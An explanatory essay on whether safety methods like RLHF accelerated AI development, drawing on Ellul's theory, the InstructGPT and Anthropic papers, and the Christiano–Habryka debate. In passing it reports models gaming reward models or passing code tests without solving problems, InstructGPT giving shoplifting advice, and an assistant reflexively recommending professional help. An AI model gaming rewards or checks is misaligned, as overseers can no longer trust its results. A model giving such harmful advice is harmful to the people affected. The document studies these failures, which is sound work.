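# AI Safety Techniques That Speed Up AI Development

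## Ellul's theory of self-augmenting technique and the claim about AI safety

People who work in AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their technical work concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some of the resulting methods also made AI systems better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer in comparisons. Companies have used it to turn raw language models into assistants that people pay for. Critics conclude that safety researchers contributed to the growth they had set out to manage.

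Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and lay theologian, described a similar pattern in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964). He argued that modern societies respond to the problems their methods create with more methods, and that this is a large part of why the methods multiply. If AI safety fits the pattern, each success in making models safe also hastens the arrival of models that need more safety work. Whether it fits depends partly on how good Ellul's theory is and partly on facts about particular methods.

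### Some terms

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. They differ from its usefulness, most clearly in a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. A base model given a question may answer it, or may produce four more questions in the same style, since lists of questions are common on the web. It may have the knowledge to answer well in either case. Training it to follow instructions can therefore make it far more useful while adding little to its capabilities.

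The alignment tax, which some writers call the "safety tax", is the performance, time or money that a developer loses by making a system safer. The tax is negative when safety training improves performance, and the critics begin their argument with cases where they think it was negative.

The counterfactual effect of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a safety method helps a laboratory release a product in November, and a rival would have released much the same thing the following April. The method brought the product forward by five months, however much money the product earned. One commenter, replying to Akash on the Effective Altruism Forum, set this comparison aside: "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most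 of what people can.) Whether the community created the race depends on those counterfactuals and uncertainties.

### Self-augmentation

Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field, that people choose for their efficiency, including accounting systems and sales campaigns as well as engines. The sociologist Frank Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, also includes bureaucracies and the habit of thinking in terms of means and goals. Ellul claimed that technique is self-augmenting, meaning that it grows largely by itself, because each advance makes further advances both possible and necessary.

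Ellul thought that technique grows mostly through small improvements, and that famous inventors mattered much less than the thousands of technicians who each make one process slightly better without seeing the whole. In *The Technological System* (1977, English 1980), a later restatement of the theory, he wrote that one "need not be intelligent or educated to make technology progress". In his view, an average student can do it, given the right equipment and enough colleagues who keep trying combinations until none are left.

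Ellul's first law is that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible. His second is that it tends to grow geometrically rather than arithmetically, because a discovery in one branch spreads to others and methods combine. Ten methods give 45 possible pairs and twenty give 190, so doubling the methods roughly quadruples the pairs. This is faster than arithmetic growth but not geometric. If combinations of any size count, *n* methods allow about 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them, and each new method doubles the total, which is geometric growth. Most combinations are useless, so the count shows only how such growth could come about. Ellul meant the laws to apply to technique as a whole, and a single branch may stall.

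The last part of Ellul's account bears most directly on AI. Technique, he wrote in 1954, "poses primarily technical problems which consequently can be resolved only by technique". In his example, a kitchen disposal unit grinds up food waste and flushes it into the drains, and the waste ends up polluting rivers. This creates two technical problems that buyers of disposal units didn't have in mind. Towns that drink from the rivers need a way to purify the water, and engineers must work out how to replace the oxygen used up by the bacteria that break down the waste.

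*The Technological System* gives more examples. French engineers built a plant at Athis-Mons that could crush 75,000 tons of old cars a year, and the country then needed an administration to organise the collection of old cars. Farmers who have used pesticides cannot simply stop, because the insects have adapted. Technology, in Ellul's phrase, "nourishes itself with its own failures". He admitted that it is banal to say that solving problems creates problems. He added that people cannot really choose to leave the new problem alone: "The absence of a choice in regard to problems is, strictly speaking, self-augmentation."

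Ellul compared technique to a market, which nobody sets out to create but which follows its own laws once enough people are buying and selling. His theory doesn't require machines to have wishes. When he wrote that one technology "appeals" to another, he meant that one group of technicians runs into a problem and another group solves it.

Ellul's remark about fertiliser is a closer match for RLHF than the kitchen sink example. The critics of AI safety describe a remedy that itself improves the product, whereas water purification only removes a reason to stop using a disposal unit. Chemical fertilisers let farmers grow the high-yielding rice and wheat of the Green Revolution, and those strains then needed chemical fertilisers.

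### Does the theory leave room for choice?

Reviewers objected to the book almost at once, and Elwell collects their criticisms. In 1965, Howard Falk rejected the idea that technique had escaped human control, and Rupert Hall thought that Ellul had too little faith in people and offered no way out of the disaster he predicted. In 2012, John Coleman took the analysis seriously but still found it close to fatalism. He argued that every social structure rests partly on acceptance and cooperation, which people can withdraw, alone or together, as they do in revolutions.

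Ellul's own material contains such a case, the United States' decision to give up its supersonic airliner. He acknowledged it as a deliberate renunciation but called such decisions very rare. His theory, however, can accommodate almost any number of them. By Ellul's figures, research and development rose from 2.4% of the US federal budget in 1948 to 12.6% in 1965, after which funding stagnated and fell. He interpreted the rise as self-augmentation and the fall as a delay before growth resumed in some other field, so it is hard to say what pattern of spending would have counted against his theory.

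The breadth of the word "technique" makes this worse. Elwell classes environmental and social movements as carriers of technique too, because they ask for regulation, planning and surveillance. By that standard, an international treaty banning larger AI models, with inspectors to enforce the ban, would also count as technique.

Ellul replied to the charge of fatalism in his foreword to the American edition. He said he was writing about groups and institutions, where one person's decision rarely has a visible effect, and describing a probable course that would become inevitable only if people kept adapting to it without thinking. Elwell adds that a theory on this scale should be judged by its accuracy, however it makes the reader feel, and that seventy years of larger organisations, closer surveillance and better-targeted propaganda have shown Ellul to be right. This answers the complaint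 about pessimism but does less to show that the theory can be tested, since a historian who thought that profit and war drive technology would have expected the same developments. Elwell partly grants this. Ellul plays down the role of governments and firms, yet military demand for artillery calculations drove early work on the computer, and the US Department of Defense developed the network that grew into the internet.

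The best reply keeps Ellul's idea that technology appears to augment itself, but explains it by competition. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that technology merely opens a door and that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new tool until one of them adopts it and gains an advantage. The others must then copy it or lose resources to that group. The outcome looks much like self-augmentation, but this account gives a mechanism that can be tested, because the pressure to adopt should ease wherever competition does. Ellul would have objected, since he regarded profit and national defence as justifications that people supply afterwards, and pointed out that socialist countries ran the same risks with the same technology. But socialist countries were in an arms race too, so his observation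 fits Dafoe's account at least as well as his own.

### The claim about AI safety, step by step

Applied to AI, the argument has five steps. Each needs its own evidence.

1. Researchers build a method for the sake of safety. The evidence is what they wrote, and who paid them, at the time. Motives are often mixed, and a method that a company would have funded anyway as product work makes a weak example.
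2. The method makes models more useful. Showing this takes a comparison of the same base model with and without the method, both on tests of capabilities and on what users prefer, because the two can come apart.
3. Wider use brings in money and researchers. Figures for revenue, investment and hiring are easy enough to find. It is much harder to say how much of a rise came from the safety method, and how much from bigger models, low prices or a good interface.
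4. Stronger models follow, sooner than they otherwise would have. Here the claim needs an estimate of the counterfactual effect, with some account of what rival developers were about to do.
5. The stronger models need new safety methods. The evidence would be old methods failing on new models. If the old ones kept working, safety research would have sped up AI once, and there would be no loop.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might progress from human-level to far superhuman ability, suggests that better alignment could speed up AI development even if it attracted no customers. Developers cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system, whether they want to deploy it or have it automate research, so unsolved alignment may directly hold back capabilities. The report raises this as a possibility, in a passage explaining why it otherwise assumes that alignment will be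 solved, and does not estimate the size of the effect.

The last step assumes, as Ellul did, that the answer to a dangerous technology has to be technical. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. Much safety research evaluates risks, and learning that a system is dangerous helps little if nobody can stop its release. The paper argues that many lines of safety research can succeed only where there is "capability restraint", meaning a real capacity to halt or steer development. Ellul could answer that the agencies and rules this requires are also technique, and by his definition they are. The difference still matters for AI because the loop depends on new customers, and a rule that stops a release does not bring the developer any.

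### Three readings

People who accept the whole chain for RLHF, for example, can still disagree about how far it applies to other safety methods. On the inherence reading, any effective safety method raises usefulness. On the selection reading, some effective methods lower usefulness, but developers adopt only those that raise it. On the choice reading, the effect depends on which projects researchers choose and how they release the results.

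If alignment means getting a system to do what developers or users intend, a better-aligned system will nearly always be more useful to somebody, which supports the inherence reading. But safety includes more than alignment. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents makes a model less useful to a toxicologist whose question it blocks by mistake. The inherence reading covers every effective safety method, so a single one that didn't increase usefulness would refute it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) may describe such a method. It reports that adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining data improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A defender of inherence can say that a better-behaved model of equal ability is still easier to sell. That may well be true, but usefulness then has to be measured separately from alignment,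 because otherwise the reading is true by definition.

Selection is the reading closest to Ellul. He called the corresponding part of his theory automatism: several methods are open at the start, and technical results sift them until one looks like the obvious choice, though nobody quite made it. Nuclear power was one of his examples. The United States chose enriched uranium, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for a bomb, and after a great deal of expense, Ellul wrote, everyone had to admit that only enriched uranium was usable. (Canada went on to run natural-uranium power stations for decades, so the sifting seems to be less strict than he thought.)

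*Alignment Pretraining* makes a modest version of the argument for AI, that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to implement and reduces capabilities little. This falls short of the full selection reading, in which developers favour techniques that bring them a net benefit. Competition could close some of the gap. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fierce competition draws both human and AI labour towards capabilities and away from safety. A developer under that pressure has less room for safety methods that bring it no net benefit.

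Selection also makes the evidence misleading. If developers drop every method that makes their products worse or more expensive, a survey of the methods in use will make inherence look true even if it is false. Methods that researchers published and found effective, but that developers never adopted, are a better test of inherence. Strong evidence against selection would be a developer that for years kept a safety measure that made its product worse or more expensive, even though no law or customer required it.

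A related problem gives some support to the choice reading. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they also give irresponsible or malicious people fine control over a model's behaviour. It proposes a programme of "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without providing that control. Fine control is also much of what customers pay for, so such work would presumably do less to speed up the industry. The programme is only a proposal for now, and the paper leaves open whether any methods avoid the tradeoff.

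Two findings would count against the choice reading. Projects that researchers picked for their small effect on capabilities might speed up development as much as any others. Or withholding a result might make no difference, because someone else soon publishes the same thing. Ellul expected the second outcome. He argued that technicians everywhere have the same equipment and face the same problems, so discoveries turn up in several places only months apart, and even industrial spies steal little of substance. If this argument is a reason to dismiss secrecy, it also weakens the critics' charge against the safety researchers who found RLHF, because if others would have found it within months, those researchers brought AI forward only by months.

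## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built the modern form of RLHF in 2017, more than five years before it reached the public in ChatGPT. One of them, Paul Christiano, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to favor the highly rated ones. He also expected simple versions to have problems, because people often can't predict an action's consequences, and because a system might behave well for a long time and then do damage too quickly for anyone to correct.

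Christiano mainly wanted to work on fixes for those failures. One was amplification, in which AI assistants help the human judge by handling parts of the question. Another was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of the judge. Both need a model that can learn from a small supply of expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF to overcome that objection.

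He wrote this account after ChatGPT's release, in answer to people who said the work had done harm, so it deserves some caution. The papers of the time mostly support it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites the concern that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values, and presents its method as a step towards addressing it. But the paper begins with the point that many tasks have goals nobody can write down as a formula, and that a way round this would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". The two motives are hard to separate because both come from the difficulty of specifying goals. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table, for example, and a robot that follows a bad formula will clean badly and may be dangerous.

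### How the method works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced what became the standard version of RLHF, which starts from a base model and has three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate these demonstrations.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and contractors rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.
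3. The model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The contractors compare answers because people are more consistent at comparing answers than at marking them out of ten. The reward model saves labour by scoring answers that people would otherwise have to read. Ouyang and colleagues' third step used 256,000 scored answers, far more than their 40 or so contractors could have read.

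The reward model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which also resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

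In training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs that the contractors compared:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, preferred answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer))

Suppose the prompt asks for a polite email declining an invitation, and the reward model scores answer A at 2.3 and answer B at 1.3. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a contractor will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the contractor chooses A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the contractor chooses B. Training then pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the answer that wasn't chosen, so it is 0.27 if the contractor chose A and 0.73 if the contractor chose B.

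A score difference of 2 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. These percentages measure how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone finds answer A very slightly better than answer B, A scores much higher. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores to make the contractors' own demonstrations average 0.

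Reinforcement learning against the reward model alone would soon go wrong, because the reward model has seen only a narrow range of answers and its scores mean little outside that range. The third step therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer *y*, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explain that the penalty also keeps the text varied and coherent.

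Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. An answer that has become 100 times as likely as before loses only 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 points. Long answers can lose much more, because the ratios for each token (a word or a piece of one) are multiplied together. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1.28 times as likely, the penalty is about 1 point, as much as the difference between the two emails above.

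### From simulated robots to summaries

Researchers had been training machines on human comparisons and ratings for years before 2017, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues claimed to be the first to show that the approach could work in the most advanced reinforcement learning systems with a reasonable amount of human feedback. They trained programs to control simulated robots and play old Atari games, without any language tasks, and hid the score from the learning program. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked closer to the goal, taking three to five seconds on average.

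With 700 comparisons per task, the method did nearly as well on eight robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true score. The Atari games were harder, and results after 5,500 comparisons varied widely. In a driving game, the method did better than one standard algorithm that used the true score, but it failed on the first level of Qbert, where short clips are confusing to watch.

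The backflip experiment best fits the method's purpose, because it is unclear how anyone would write a formula that rewards a backflip. A simulated hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the learning programs did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and labour, at the US minimum wage, about $36. This answered the complaint that human feedback was too expensive.

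It took two more years to apply the method to language models. Christiano recalls that a mid-2017 prototype did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI, wanting to start with RLHF and move on to debate, and he started a larger team in 2018. Ziegler and colleagues reported the team's results in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). When they used 5,000 human comparisons to train the model to continue stories with vivid physical description, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

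The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the text but skipped irrelevant openings. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instruction about copying, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three sentences of the text. The models had learned to produce what the labellers approved of, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. This was a small, harmless case of the problem that worried Christiano.

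In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and kept in much closer touch with their labellers. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In 61% of cases, labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those the posters had written themselves. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. The feedback-trained models did better partly because their summaries were longer, and controlling for length lowers their scores by about five percentage points.

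The comparison with the larger model is somewhat unfair because that model learned to imitate whatever Reddit users had written, while collecting the human preference judgments took thousands of hours of paid and closely supervised work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of good human demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on demonstrations would have worked as well. This matters for the claim that safety research sped up AI development, because imitation was already a standard way to adapt language models.

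Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of training too hard against the reward model. Light training produced summaries that people liked more, but heavier training made the summaries worse while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The drift penalty limits this problem but does not solve it. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in extending human feedback to tasks where people cannot easily judge the output, which is consistent with Christiano's later account of his aims.

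### InstructGPT

Christiano recalls that the safety team's work in 2020 polished the method "to the point where it seemed to be production-ready", and that some of the team then began applying it in OpenAI's products. The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues present as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. They started from versions of GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, most of them from OpenAI's customers.

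Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it.

The training took under 2% as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning run took 60. These figures leave out the labellers' pay and the experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than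 training larger ones.

Training with human feedback makes large models a better investment, because it is a cheap final stage that makes each of them more valuable. Larger models also still perform better when trained this way. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model clearly beat their 1.3-billion-parameter one.

Alignment training lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard benchmarks, an effect called an alignment tax. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. "With examples" means the prompt included some solved examples of the task.

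| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

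The remedy, shown in the last column, was to keep training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning. This roughly doubled the training time of that stage. It recovered most of the losses in tests with examples, and the model ended up ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it recovered little on DROP without examples. Strengthening the drift penalty instead did not restore the scores, even at 100 times the usual strength on the smallest model.

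Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax for the sake of safety. They argued that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that people would then have a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. This fits the selection reading, in which developers adopt only profitable safety methods. Here, however, the researchers expected that selection and designed a method that developers would adopt, before any manager or customer was involved. A safety team that thinks this way will tend to produce methods that help sales, even if other effective methods exist.

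The gains in safety were more mixed than the gains in usefulness. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.20 when prompted for respectful text, compared with 0.23 for GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two scored about the same. When prompted for offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 scored 0.29.

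Another test prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced more questions of the same kind, and InstructGPT produced advice. The labellers had prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, so the model did what users intended even when they intended harm. This counts as success by the usual definition of alignment, and it is also the misuse problem that *Misalignment or misuse?* describes.

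### How the tax changed with model size

A group at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, trained models to be harmless as well as helpful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They skipped the demonstrations and started with comparisons. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the researchers could train against it.

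Bai and colleagues' small models scored much lower on a wide range of benchmarks after training. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. Bai and colleagues call this improvement an "alignment bonus" and place the change from loss to gain at around 10 billion parameters.

Model size may not be the whole explanation. Almost all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so they suited the large models best. The multiple-choice tests also listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was larger than any of Anthropic's models, but it lost points on HellaSwag until its developers mixed in pretraining text, while Anthropic's large models gained. The demonstrations may be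 part of the reason. A GPT-3 trained only to imitate demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, fell from 27.5 to 15.8 on DROP with no examples in the prompt. The size of RLHF's alignment tax seems to depend on the training details and the choice of benchmarks, so a single figure for it would mean little.

Bai and colleagues also concluded that safety research on small models can mislead, since someone with access only to those models would have thought that RLHF damages performance. If they are right, safety teams have a reason to want models near the frontier, and a company founded for safety has a reason to build them. Safety work could then speed up AI development by creating demand for large models to study, even if none of its methods improved a product.

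Crowdworkers rated a model trained only for helpfulness as more helpful than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the helpfulness-only model was also far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Some early versions of the assistant responded to any expression of unhappiness by recommending professional help. Larger reward models handled the conflict between the two goals better, but Bai and colleagues expected some of it to remain.

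RLHF is a poor example for the inherence reading, in which every effective safety method raises usefulness. Training for helpfulness raised usefulness by design, since crowdworkers were judging usefulness, but training for harmlessness lowered it, at least for the person typing. Anthropic pursued harmlessness anyway, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's own judgements. This is still consistent with the selection reading, because many of the customers are businesses, and a business will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult the people it serves.

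### New ability or easier use

RLHF made language models much more useful, but it is less clear that it made them more capable. Suppose a base model gives a good answer to some question on 2% of tries. A user who asks once will rarely get a good answer, but a researcher who asks 100 times and picks the best answer will get a good one 87% of the time, since 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> is about 0.87. If RLHF raises the success rate on a single try to 80%, the model becomes far more useful to the user but gains hardly any new ability. Researchers would say that the training elicited an ability the model already had.

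Much of the evidence from 2022 fits this picture. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could also answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a well-chosen set of examples in its prompt. On the reward model's scale, those percentages correspond to differences of about 1.7 and 0.9. Someone with an hour to spend on finding a good prompt could thus close about half the gap without any training. (Two of the researchers held a competition to find the prompt, and had an hour each.)

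The programming results are similar. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had already learned to write Python, using conversations that contained almost no code. The largest model got better at programming problems, and the gain remained when it had up to 100 attempts at each one. This seems to show new ability, but a good prompt gave the code model slightly better results without RLHF. RLHF also did not help when the prompt contained faulty code, a case where models without RLHF tend to write worse code.

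Bai and colleagues also raise the theoretical question, which they call "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They observed that for much of the training, the score rose in proportion to the square root of the drift from the starting model. They would expect this if training made only small changes to the model, and they tentatively link it to bringing out existing behaviour. Choosing the best of *N* answers from the starting model produces a drift of roughly log *N*, so the best of 16 gives about 2.8. A drift of 20 would be like choosing the best of 485 million answers. Nobody could have used an ability that appeared only once in 485 million tries, even if the starting model had it in theory.

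RLHF can teach new skills. The simulated robot of 2017 began with random movements and learned to do a backflip. RLHF taught language models fewer new skills because pretraining had already given them many, and because the RLHF of 2019 to 2022 was short and penalized moving far from the starting model. Longer training or a weaker starting model could lead it to teach more.

Strong evidence supports the second step of the argument about AI safety, that RLHF makes models more useful, and this holds even if RLHF only elicited abilities that pretrained models already had. But in that case, RLHF would have led to more powerful models mainly through customers and investors, who saw for the first time what pretrained models could do and paid for bigger ones. A method that directly added abilities would have sped up AI even if it had stayed inside a laboratory.

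RLHF's counterfactual effect is also smaller if it elicits abilities a model already has, because there is usually more than one way to do that. Prompting brought out some of these abilities, and training on good demonstrations brought out more. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations did better than GPT-3 with a good prompt, though labellers preferred the full InstructGPT to it 73% of the time. RLHF itself deserves credit or blame for that last improvement, and for however much it encouraged companies to try any of these methods.

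Elicited abilities can be harmful. As the grocery store example suggests, a model that gives the answer on the first try is much more useful to someone who wants help with a crime than one that might give it on the fiftieth.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

RLHF makes up a smaller share of post-training now than it did in 2022. From late 2024, leading developers added long runs of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program runs the model's code against a set of tests, or compares its solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and the result replaces the reward model's score. These checks are harder to fool than a reward model, so training can continue much longer before the scores stop reflecting how well the model solves the problems. Models still sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem.

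Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming in 2025 and 2026. Preference training remains the usual method for what a program cannot check, such as tone, essay quality, or when to refuse a request. The Chinese developer DeepSeek combined the two in its R1 model of January 2025. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward correct answers in mathematics and code, and reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness.

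The critics' case is weaker for training on checkable answers than for RLHF. Reinforcement learning with a known score is older than RLHF, and its basic idea did not come from safety research. It was the standard that Christiano and colleagues were trying to match in 2017. Safety research may still have contributed to the engineering. Christiano recalls that the 2019 project had to build significant infrastructure for working with language models at scale, and training on checkable answers needs the same general kind of infrastructure. It is hard to establish from outside the companies how much later developers benefited from that early work.

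## ChatGPT and the dispute over how much RLHF sped up AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview and expected little from it. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT, with some conversations added to the data. John Schulman, who led the project, said it scored about the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that software developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. He thought the difference was that the new one was "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", but he admitted that the team didn't understand why it had spread so fast.

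Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, and they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. According to Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023), OpenAI temporarily diverted part of its training supercomputer to ChatGPT to meet demand and gave work on GPT-4 lower priority.

Christiano defended RLHF research that same month in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was "very confused" to read this just after ChatGPT's success. Habryka saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and had about the same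 effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Habryka also complained that he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano doubting this because, if it were true, people who cared more about capabilities would already be working on RLHF, but he said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to build RLHF eventually, and that the safety team had simply done it before it mattered commercially.

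Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly with ordinary users and making it easy for them to try. He added that people had missed how good language models had become since GPT-3, so the news spread quickly when they finally saw one. He thought supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good dialogues, would have had much the same effect. Ajeya Cotra, another commenter, also gave most of the credit to a free and convenient chat interface.

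### From dollars to weeks

Part of the disagreement over the $10 billion was a misunderstanding. Christiano at first took it as a claim about OpenAI's valuation or the money going into OpenAI, and found it implausible. Habryka meant investment in AI everywhere, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, which he guessed would total between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars would be 2% to 5% of that total. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that.

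Christiano then converted the percentages into time. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% to 5% more spending would produce 1 to 2.6 extra weeks of progress. But each extra dollar usually buys less progress than the last. If progress grew with the square root of spending, the gain would be about half as large. He guessed that a single year of extra investment added less than a week of progress, while Habryka's guess for ChatGPT's whole effect was much higher.

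| Change | Who estimated it | Time by which it brought AGI or similarly powerful AI forward |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2% to 5% more investment for one year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2% to 5% more investment in total | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

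Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, making it three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this assumption alone could account for most of the gap. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies. He thought more companies in the race would make regulation harder, and he trusted Google and Microsoft less than the smaller laboratories that led the field at the time. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation, since they can afford its costs better than small rivals can.

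All of these figures are guesses, and some of the inputs are uncertain. One commenter checked the investment figure by estimating how many people it would employ. If a big technology company spent $50 billion on AI, with $600,000 of equipment for each $300,000 salary, the money would pay for about 55,000 people, which is between a quarter and a half of such a company's staff. The commenter thought $50 billion was more likely to be the total for all the major companies together. A lower total would make Habryka's $10 billion a larger share of AI investment, and so imply a larger speedup.

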